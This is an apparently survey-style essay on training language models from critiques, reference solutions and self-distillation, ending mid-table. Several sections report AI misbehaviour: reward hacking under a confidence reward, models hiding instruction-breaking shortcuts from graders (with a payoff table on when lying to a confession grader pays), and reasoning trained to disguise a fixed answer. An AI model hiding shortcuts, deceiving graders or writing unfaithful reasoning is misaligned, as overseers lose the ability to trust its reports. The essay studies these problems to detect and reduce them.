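Critique fine-tuning, which Wang, Yue and Chen introduced in 2025, trains a model to imitate critiques of solutions instead of the solutions themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight benchmarks from 32.0% to 34.8%, while imitating expert solutions raised it to 33.0%. With Qwen3-8B, critique fine-tuning scored lower than imitating solutions, at 54.2% against 56.3%. Ordinary GRPO scored higher than both methods, reaching 41.2% with Qwen2.5-7B and 63.8% with Qwen3-8B.

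Critique reinforcement learning trains a model to judge answers without giving it a critique to imitate. In Ruan and colleagues' version, the model reads a programming problem and a proposed program written by a different model, reasons about the program, and ends with a verdict of true or false. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. To determine the right verdict, the program is run on a set of tests and counts as correct if it passes more than 80% of them.

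Ruan and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary programming practice with this exercise. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score on coding benchmarks, which was 44.8% before any of this training.

| Share of critique exercises | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 46.2% |
| 100% | 44.5% |

A little critique practice helped, and practising nothing else left the model slightly worse at writing programs than before. The 20% mixture also raised its average on four kinds of logic puzzle to 52.8%, compared with 48.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the coding scores, because the training included no such puzzles. (The researchers also used one of the coding benchmarks to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably inflated its score on that benchmark.)

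The same model gained nothing from judging its own finished programs. Ruan and colleagues suggest that critique practice makes the model reason more thoroughly before it answers, which is consistent with its longer reasoning. The practice may therefore improve the model's first attempt without giving it a reliable way to check that attempt afterwards.

One weakness of rewarding correct verdicts is that random guessing earns the reward half the time. Tang and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. The Qwen critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but its feedback raised the accuracy of revised answers to only 15.0%. Many critiques reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and others gave vague advice or restated the problem.

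They therefore added a reward for critiques that lead to better revisions. When the critic correctly rejects an answer, another copy of the model uses its advice to write eight new solutions. The total reward is

R = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ · (share of the new solutions that are correct)

The second term is zero unless the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer, and λ sets its weight. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning for verdicts alone raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. Further training with λ = 1 raised it to 21.2%, while the same amount of further training without the second term raised it to 19.6%. The second term also added one to two points on two other sets of problems. Most of the improvement thus came from rewarding correct verdicts, helped by critiques that grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

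Judging a critique by its results is better than judging it by how it reads, but it also gives the critic an incentive to include the solution in its advice. For the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked leaking the solution, but the reward doesn't distinguish an explanation of the error from a worked answer.

### Using critiques to reach new solutions

With ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails, because all the rewards equal the group's average. In that case, Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, gives the model a critique of each attempt and has it try again. The model then trains on the original attempts and some of the revisions, preferably correct ones.

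After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. When told that its solution was wrong, it revised the solution correctly for 7.1% of these questions, and for 6.9% when also given the correct final answer. When given a step-by-step critique, it did so for 55.4%. Students had similar difficulty when definitions did not show them how to judge their own examples.

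The differences after training were smaller:

| Feedback on failed attempts | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Qwen3-8B, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "Incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques for Qwen2.5-7B. It is a stronger model, and its critiques may have given away much of the solution. But Qwen3-8B did almost as well with its own critiques, averaging 68.1%, so help from a stronger model cannot explain the whole gain. (The paper's summary credits self-critique with a gain of 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024, while its table shows a gain of 10 points, or three problems.)

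The contribution of critiques is also less clear when the changes are added one at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, including one randomly chosen revision raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added another 0.7. Giving extra weight to the parts of revisions that the model had given a low probability added the most, 3.1 points. The critiques seem to help mainly by leading the model to solutions it would rarely have found, which the training then has to emphasise.

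Hassell and colleagues use reference answers without changing the model's weights. A critic sees a question, the correct answer and the model's response, and writes an explanation and a general lesson. The system stores these and retrieves the most relevant ones for new questions. Across six models and seven tasks, accuracy was on average 8.1 points higher than without memory, and 4.6 points higher than when the system retrieved similar questions with only their correct answers.

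Critic models sometimes stuck to their own wrong conclusion even when given the correct answer. Hassell and colleagues reduced this by requiring the critic to restate the correct answer and label the response right or wrong before explaining anything. Loibl and Leuders's prompts to compare right and wrong solutions probably helped students for a similar reason.

### Agreement and self-preference as rewards

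When no correct answers are available, a model's answer can be checked against its other attempts at the same question. The simplest method treats the majority answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of nine attempts will be right about 73% of the time. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and training will mostly reinforce the wrong answer.

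Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, try to make this standard more stable. Their model compares two responses to a request, writes a critique and states which response is better. Each preference counts as −1 or +1. The label used for training is the sign of a sum:

Label = sign(average of the current votes + average of the earlier labels)

For example, if five of eight votes favour the first response, the current average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the label favours the second response even though most current votes favour the first. Each vote scores 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it. Among the critiques with a matching vote, those most similar in meaning to the rest score another 0.1.

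Qwen3-8B's average on five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 71.7% for majority voting and 72.5% for reinforcement learning with human labels. So agreement can be a useful signal for a model that is already right fairly often. (The human-labelled comparison may not show the most that labels can achieve, since they came from a different dataset than the tests.)

Liang and colleagues also replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one for token-level confidence, the probability that the model gives to the words it writes. They tried this with Qwen3-4B on two benchmarks:

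| Bonus for critiques | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 52.0% | 66.7% |
| Similarity to the other critiques | 80.3% | 56.1% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in the final 128 tokens | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% |

Rewarding confidence was worse than giving no bonus. The whole drop relative to the similarity bonus came from JudgeBench, which counts a judgement as correct only if the model makes it with the responses in both orders. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which the model becomes overconfident in wrong tokens and its outputs become more uniform. This is plausible, because the reward increases with confidence whether or not the critique is right, but they did not measure either effect directly.

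A model can also compare its attempts with one another and reward the ones it judges better. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) do this in *AudioRSI* with a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The model writes eight reasoning paths for each question, and a copy of it judges each pair. Each path gets 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and its total is divided by seven, the number of opponents. This score is added to a reward for a correct answer. Every 200 steps, the latest version of the model becomes the judge, provided its accuracy hasn't fallen.

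The judge has access to the recording, so it can reject a path that describes a sound that isn't there. The trained model scored 76.1% on one benchmark, compared with 74.6% for a system trained from the same model on the same data without self-judgement. It scored 0.4 and 3.1 points higher than that system on two others. These gains are modest, and training rewarded correct answers throughout, so they don't show that a model's preferences would be enough by themselves.

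### Confessions

A critique assesses whether an answer is right, but a model can break its instructions and still give an answer that looks right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model.

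VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* explains that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards several qualities at once, such as correctness, style and safety. A model might therefore get a higher reward by hiding a shortcut than by mentioning it. In confession training, the model first answers and receives the usual reward. It then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and the reward for this report depends only on how honest it is.

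Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare the report to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unlike a person who turns himself in, the model keeps whatever it gained from the misconduct.

Suppose the model has earned a reward of 1 with a shortcut that its grader missed. An honest confession earns another 1, and the confession grader accepts a false denial with probability m.

| Rule | Total for admitting the shortcut | Expected total for denying it |
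| --- | --- | --- |
| The model keeps its first reward | 2 | 1 + m |
| An admission cancels the first reward | 1 | 1 + m |

If the model keeps its first reward after admitting the shortcut, it gets more reward on average by admitting it than by lying, as long as the grader has any chance of catching the lie. Lying becomes the better choice if an admission cancels that reward and the grader can be fooled at all. If the grader never catches a lie, the model has no reason to confess under either rule.

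In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is encouraging, but the figure depends on both how often the model breaks its instructions and how often it confesses when it does. A model that broke its instructions 4.4% of the time and never confessed would get the same result as one that broke them 44% of the time and confessed to nine-tenths of its violations. The share of violations that the model admits is a better measure of the honesty of its confessions.

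The rate of false confessions also matters, so a reward for honesty has to penalise them as well as false denials. A model that confessed to everything would never hide a violation, but its confessions would be as uninformative as the stock admissions of Karvonen and colleagues' model.

Like verbalisation fine-tuning, confession training aims to make misconduct visible but doesn't directly discourage it, so someone still has to act on the report. Developers could reject answers that come with a confession, or use confessions to find faults in the training process. Using confessions to reduce the reward for the original answer would bring back the incentive to hide misconduct.

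The most serious limit is that a model can't report faults it doesn't recognise. If it misreads an ambiguous instruction, or invents a fact and takes it to be true, it can honestly report that it did nothing wrong. Training could reward it for admitting such faults when the grader knows about them, but the model would have to get better at detecting its own errors, which is where self-critique has worked least well. Asking the model to confess may reveal what it knows but left out, but finding errors it doesn't recognise still takes a reference answer, a test or another reader.

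## Comparing an attempt with a known solution

A known solution can reveal mistakes that a model would miss in its own work. The simplest way to use one is to train the model to copy it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of conversation data. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on factual questions, coding problems and exam questions did not improve, and sometimes fell.

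In one example, ChatGPT used an overview, a list of differences and a summary to explain how one learning algorithm improves on another. A model trained to imitate ChatGPT gave an answer with the same layout and authoritative tone, but the content was wrong. Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of one kind of factual question brought the imitator's accuracy on such questions close to ChatGPT's.

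That result is partly outdated, because developers have since had more success training models to copy long reasoning from stronger ones. (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which appears below, was trained this way.) But it is still a clear case of surface imitation that human judges failed to notice.

Another weakness of copying is that the model practises continuing someone else's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

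### Scoring an attempt with the solution in view

On-policy self-distillation avoids this mismatch and is the closest machine version of Franklin's exercise. "On-policy" means that the model trains on attempts it has just written. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in January 2026. One round works like this:

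1. The model, in the role of student, writes several attempts at a question.
2. The training system collects feedback on each attempt. This can be a correct attempt from the same group, an error message from running the code, or both.
3. A copy of the model, in the role of teacher, reads the question and the feedback. It writes nothing. It goes through the student's attempt and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
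4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

The feedback is privileged context, meaning information that is available in training and absent in use. For a question x, feedback f and attempt y, the loss is

L = Σ D( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ), summed over the positions t in the attempt

where D is the KL divergence and y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before position t. Training treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise, the loss could fall simply because the model learned to ignore the feedback.

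In one example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote range(1, n + 1), and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's range stops just before its second number, so the mistake is the "+ 1". The table uses invented probabilities to show how the loss would work. For simplicity, it treats the end of the expression as four tokens and allows only one alternative at each position.

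| Token in the attempt | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher ÷ student) | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| n | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.02 |
| + 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 1.76 |
| ) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the loss of 1.78 comes from "+ 1", so training makes that token much less likely and hardly changes the others. The closing bracket gets a high probability because the teacher predicts what follows "n + 1", even though it would probably not have written "+ 1" itself. GRPO would give the whole answer a single reward and penalize all four tokens equally. In the real example, the disagreement was similarly concentrated, although the feedback did not contain the corrected code.

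On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy and GRPO 66.6%. About two-thirds of this difference came from Olmo3-7B on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology for both models. On competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

SDPO's gain over GRPO came partly from the content of the feedback and partly from scoring each token separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one number per attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Giving the teacher both a correct attempt and the error output worked better than giving it either alone. Adding the student's original attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher then favoured what the student had already written.

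The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback. Larger Qwen3 models gained the most, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Students who graded themselves while looking at the correct definition had a similar problem when they could not tell which differences mattered.

SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one example, the question was how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, wrote that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning. The shorter answer certainly wastes less effort, but it is an educated guess made with very little hesitation. The model wrote that such values typically fall between 2.0 and 3.0 and picked 2.61, the only option in that range.

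### The loss of expressed uncertainty

In mathematics, the same method made answers shorter and worse. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, traced the problem to how a model writes when it can see the solution. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied what else the model could see and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

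| What the model could see | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 is due to the model writing much shorter responses. The model also used uncertainty words less often, about 5 per 1,000 tokens, down from about 14.

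This is fine while the solution stays in view, since a model that can read the solution has little to be unsure about. It becomes a problem when a model that can't see the solution learns from the text. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
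| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Correct responses written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every training response was correct, so wrong answers cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learned to write with a confidence that only access to the solution had justified. This would be an unusual kind of surface imitation, since the model would be copying its own style from when it knew more. However, the guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the model may have lost accuracy because it learned to stop early. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from stopping early and how much from no longer expressing doubt.

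Self-distillation on the model's own attempts did similar harm. GRPO training on 14,000 mathematics problems raised the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with the full solution lowered performance by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. Showing the teacher only the final write-up did less harm but still left the model below its starting point. Qwen3-8B also fell below its starting point on AIME 2024.

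Kim and colleagues got these results with a frozen teacher. When they let the teacher change slowly along with the student, accuracy fell further, probably because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher in the next round. But in programming, Hübotter and colleagues had found that a slowly changing teacher did slightly better than a frozen one.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether losing the uncertainty words was itself harmful. They trained the DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO, which involves no solution, but penalised the ten words directly. In GRPO, a positive advantage A makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. They replaced A with

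A′ = min(A, −0.5)

wherever the model had written one of the ten words, so training discouraged these words even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

So the words were doing something useful, or at least something that training could not remove without cost. But "wait" and "check" usually introduce a second look at the work, so penalising them also penalises checking. The experiment does not show that the model's doubts were well placed, only that it solved fewer problems when training suppressed them. (*First Try Matters* found that most checks after a first answer merely confirm it. The words in this experiment also appear earlier, while the model is still choosing an approach, and may matter more there.)

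### Why chemistry improved and broad mathematics did not

SDPO also removed most expressions of doubt in chemistry, where accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to how varied the problems are. The chemistry dataset had 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions were of the same types. The mathematics training covered a wide range of problems, and the tests used other problems.

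For programming, the training and test sets contained the same 131 questions, but some of the checks on each program were held back until the test. SDPO therefore improved LiveCodeBench results on problems the model had already practised.

Kim and colleagues examined variety within a single subject by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics questions. With up to 128 questions, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training questions and shortened responses up to eightfold. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, GRPO improved as the number of training questions grew. SDPO lowered performance most with few training questions, and it still left the model below its starting point with the full set.

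This makes sense if doubt is mainly useful on unfamiliar problems. A model that has practised a type of problem can go straight to the method, but on a new type it may need to try an approach and abandon it. The experiment that varied the number of questions supports this better than the comparison between chemistry and mathematics, because those subjects differ in many other ways.

Self-distillation does not always harm mathematical performance, though. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) used an earlier method, OPSD, in which the teacher model receives a complete reference solution. OPSD raised Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics competitions from 61.8% to 64.8%. After this training, the DeepSeek model scored 54.4% on AIME 2024, almost the same as it scored without the training in Kim and colleagues' tests.

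The length and style of the student's attempts may explain much of the disagreement. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that can either answer directly or reason at length first. On the same problems, solutions and tests, the models later performed better with extended reasoning if they had written short, direct attempts during training, and worse if they had written long reasoning. The drop in Kim and colleagues' experiments was also largest for a model that reasons at length.

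Zhang and colleagues also found reason to doubt that the loss of uncertainty words fully explains the harm. The teacher lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in both short and long attempts, but only training on the long ones did harm. Exempting these words from the loss, or giving them less weight, barely changed how often the model used them and did not improve accuracy. However, they tried this only with the short attempts, where training was already helping, so the result doesn't contradict the penalty experiment, which made a long-reasoning model worse.

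### What the model learns from the solution

When the teacher has read a solution, the student could learn a method from it, or only a style, such as writing more confidently. Alternatively, the solution might hardly matter because the teacher's prompt would improve the student whatever solution it contained.

Zhang and colleagues tested the last possibility by giving the teacher no solution. They also prepared six versions of the information for each of 5,319 problems, from the answer alone to a complete reasoning trace. The table shows how much some of these improved Qwen3-1.7B after 100 training steps.

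| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| A complete reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared even when the teacher saw no solution. This was possible because the teacher used extended reasoning while the student answered directly, so their predictions differed even when they saw the same problem. The student gained most on problems that the untrained model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with extended reasoning. Training therefore seems to have made existing abilities easier to use.

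Training with the polished solution raised accuracy by 1.3 points more than training without a solution, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. The solution's content still had some effect, since accuracy fell by about two points when Zhang and colleagues replaced the right solution with an equally long one to a different problem. In the other model, SmolLM3-3B, a complete trace added two points after 50 steps, but by step 100 the model scored below its starting point in every version of the training they compared.

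Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found little difference between right and wrong solutions as guides for the student, although a wrong solution should be a worse guide if the student learns a method. They trained models with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, some with images. The solutions came from a larger expert model, and they used only problems for which it had produced both a right and a wrong solution.

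| Training | Change on text problems, in points | Change on problems with images, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-distillation, correct expert solutions | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation, incorrect expert solutions | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Self-distillation, the model's own correct solutions | +0.83 | +1.02 |
| Copying correct expert solutions | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Copying incorrect expert solutions | +0.56 | +0.93 |

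Radevski and colleagues conclude that errors in a solution matter when a model copies it, but hardly matter when the solution only informs the teacher. The claim about copying holds for problems with images. On text problems, however, copying correct solutions did more harm than copying incorrect ones, so something other than the solutions' correctness must have caused the damage.

To see why wrong solutions worked, they measured the direction in which the teacher pushed each of the student's predictions. A cosine similarity of 1 means two solutions push the predictions in the same direction.

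| Compared with one correct solution | Similarity, problems with images | Similarity, text problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same solution with a wrong final answer | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Another correct solution | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| A correct solution to a different problem | 0.34 | 0.63 |

An incorrect solution pushed the student in almost the same direction as a second correct one. This is plausible because the expert had solved each of these problems at least once, so its failures were probably near misses with a good deal of sound reasoning. Training also cut off the student's attempts at 1,024 tokens, and 69% of them had not reached an answer by then, so the final answer had little chance to matter.

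The last row helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the prompt. For problems with images, a solution to a different problem produced only about a quarter as much push as a relevant one, and in a rather different direction, so the student must have been responding mostly to the solution's content. For text problems, an irrelevant solution kept about half of the push and much of its direction, so the prompt accounted for a large share of the effect. Style could contribute in both cases, because the expert wrote all of these solutions.

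Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, went further and showed the teacher only the student's own finished attempt, with a warning that it might be misleading. Qwen3-4B's average on eleven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 70.5%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 74.6% to 76.7%. Self-distillation with answers from a much larger model raised Qwen3-4B's average only to 65.0% and left Qwen3-8B's at 74.6%.

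A teacher that has read only the student's attempt can't pass on a method that the model does not already have. But the training did include some judgement of quality. An untrained copy of the model rated each attempt, and Pan and colleagues gave more weight to attempts with high, confident ratings. They also gave more weight to attempts that the student had been unsure about. The smaller model's gain may partly reflect better presentation of answers it could already work out. Its score on one set of science problems rose from 35.8% to 70.7% in 150 training steps, which is probably too few for it to have learned enough new science to explain the whole rise.

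Which correct solution the teacher is given can change what the student learns. Saadi and Wang kept the problem and the student's attempt fixed and swapped one correct solution for another. In one case, the teacher's five most likely next tokens under each solution had only one token in common. Such differences are not always a fault, because an algebraic solution and a geometric one can reasonably call for different next steps. But the student isn't given the teacher's solution, so its target changes even though its input stays the same.

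Their remedy is to hide random parts of the solution, typically 30% of its tokens, in four different ways and average the teacher's four predictions. Let q_M be the teacher's prediction from a partial solution M, q* the average over all possible partial solutions, and p the student's prediction. Then

average of D(q_M ‖ p) = average of D(q_M ‖ q*) + D(q* ‖ p)

The student can't change the first term on the right, which measures how much the partial solutions disagree. It can only reduce the second, so training it on partial solutions one at a time has the same ideal result as training it on their average. In that average, predictions that depend on one particular phrase or step carry less weight than predictions that persist when different parts are omitted.

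Averaging made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of 500 problems. It also raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points over OPSD for four models. Most of the information the student can use is therefore probably common to different parts of a solution, and the exact wording and order seem to hinder learning slightly.

### Reasoning rebuilt from a known answer

In the methods above, the teacher only scores what the student wrote. Developers can also have a model write the reasoning that leads to a known solution and train on that text. This is attractive for very hard problems, where the model never succeeds alone and so gets no reward.

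*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) starts from solutions by human experts. These solutions leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, and copying them directly made models worse. Mendes and colleagues therefore told the model to expand each solution while reading it, filling the gaps and writing as if it were solving the problem without guidance.

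Models that reason at length often mentioned the solution despite the instructions, and they corrected themselves less than usual. Some of the reasoning also contained forced steps. In one example, the model derived a result with an irrational part and ignored that part to reach the answer it had been shown.

To make the text more natural, Mendes and colleagues let a copy of the model that had not seen the solution propose each token. They kept the token if the copy with the solution gave it a high enough probability, and otherwise let that copy choose. They also trained the student to avoid forced steps, using the loss

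L = D(student ‖ full) − γ · D(student ‖ partial), summed over the tokens

Here "full" is the model given the whole solution, and "partial" is the same model given only a list of the intermediate results. With only that list, the model is likely to jump from one result to the next. Moving away from the "partial" predictions, with a strength set by γ, should therefore discourage jumping.

With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method improved the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would be right by up to 31%. Ordinary training on the rebuilt reasoning, without the second term, gave high accuracy on the training problems but worse results than the full method on new ones. An older technique called rationalisation, in which the model explains a final answer given without a solution, made the model worse than no training. Both the ordinary training and rationalisation results fit the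 idea that the model learned to fill in steps towards answers it had already been given, although the ordinary training result could also be memorisation.

Reasoning of this kind does not faithfully describe how the writer reached its answer, because the solution in the prompt determined the conclusion and the writer was instructed to leave that out. It therefore fails Barez and colleagues' second condition, that the conclusion should depend on the stated steps and not on something unmentioned. Turpin and colleagues' verbalisation fine-tuning also edits reasoning to fit a known answer, but the edited text must mention the cue that led to that answer.

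A model trained on disguised reasoning will not have the solution in view when it is used, so it may have learned a method and be following it faithfully. But its training text also contains many confident derivations written to fit a conclusion that was already fixed. If the model later settles on an answer early, or finds one in the prompt, it has been trained to write the kind of text that would hide this. The risk is plausible but untested, because Mendes and colleagues measured accuracy and not faithfulness.

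Accuracy would be a poor guide to whether rebuilt reasoning matches the original. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning rebuilt from final answers can train student models as well as the original reasoning does, but they warn that this does not show that anyone has recovered the original.

### Matching features instead of words

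Copying a solution penalises a model for using different words, even when they would do equally well. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, try to avoid this with energy-based fine-tuning. The model writes several short continuations of a text, and a frozen copy of the original model reads each of them along with the real continuation. The method takes activations from three depths of the frozen copy as a list of features, φ. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of the real one, y:

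Loss = ‖ average of φ(ŷ) − φ(y) ‖²

Each of the n continuations ŷⱼ gets the reward

rⱼ = 2 φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(y) − (2 / (n − 1)) · Σ φ(ŷⱼ)·φ(ŷₖ), summed over the other continuations k

The first term rewards similarity to the real continuation, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other continuations. In *New fine-tuning of language models*, Lara and Domingo-Enrich give the example "The kids were excited because…", whose real continuation is "it was the last day of school." The table adds invented features, with only two numbers for each continuation, which are (1, 0) for the real one.

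| Model's continuation | Features | First term | Second term | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the summer break was starting | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| the circus was in town | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| the weather was nice | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The first continuation gets the highest reward even though it shares almost no words with the original. If all three had the features (1, 0), each would get a reward of 2 − 2 = 0, and there would be nothing left to correct.

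Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with copying and with reinforcement learning, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed their tests and translations that overlapped with a reference.

| Training | Coding, trained on questions and answers | Coding, trained on raw code | Translation quality (COMET) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.4% | 47.3% | 64.4 |
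| Copying | 48.3% | 50.4% | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | Not applicable | 69.7 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 54.8% | 72.5 |

Energy-based fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning without needing tests of correctness. It also improved results in programming languages absent from the training data, while copying worsened them. On the coding questions, it made the model better at predicting the reference text word for word than copying did, while reinforcement learning made it much worse. Jelassi and colleagues call this better calibration, meaning that the model's output resembles real text on average. They did not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

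Lara and Domingo-Enrich describe the method as matching meaning instead of tokens, but one of the paper's experiments makes this doubtful. When Jelassi and colleagues gave the frozen copy random weights, so that it had learned nothing about language, results got only modestly worse. A larger frozen model, which should represent meaning better, gave no clear improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the model on its own continuations and comparing them as wholes, and any sufficiently detailed summary of the text may be enough for that comparison.

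## Training confidence on the gap between predicted and actual success

Self-distillation can make a model write as if it had seen the solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, from April 2026, Zhang and colleagues argue that it does the same to the confidence a model states. The copy of the model that acts as teacher has seen the solution and is right to be sure, but the model itself has not and is wrong to be equally sure. (Students who predict their test results with the answer in front of them make a similar mistake.)

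Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. If it always states a confidence of 0.98, its expected Brier score is

0.4 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.6 × 0.98² ≈ 0.58

If the model states a confidence of 0.40 instead, its expected score is much better, at 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, even though its answers are the same.

### Three propositions about copied certainty

Zhang and colleagues support the argument with three propositions:

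1. If the solution helps to predict whether an answer will be right, no rule that uses only the question can always reproduce the copy's confidence. The best guess, judged by squared error, is the model's own success rate.
2. Seeing the solution narrows, on average, the range of reasoning the copy might write. Training pushes the model towards this narrower range without giving it the information that justified it.
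3. Developers choose helpful context, such as correct solutions. The copy is therefore more likely to succeed than the model, and a model that adopts the copy's confidence will overestimate its chances.

The mathematics is simple, and the third proposition nearly assumes its conclusion. The third proposition also conflicts with part of the first, because the model's own success rate is the best guess only if the extra context leaves the chance of success unchanged on average. The second proposition is about how varied the reasoning is. Less varied reasoning plausibly leads to higher stated confidence, but the proof does not show this.

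The argument also omits one way the copy could help. The copy scores the model's own attempt, so a copy given the solution could detect a wrong attempt and assign a high probability to a low confidence number at the end of it. Learning from such numbers would improve calibration. The prompt may be one reason this doesn't happen. In an example from the tool-use experiments, the demonstration shown to the copy ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the copy may repeat.

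### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose faster

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of self-distillation. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) shows a copy of the model an expert demonstration, while their version of SDPO shows it one of the model's own successful attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions.

| Training | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap, in points |
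| --- | --- | --- | --- |
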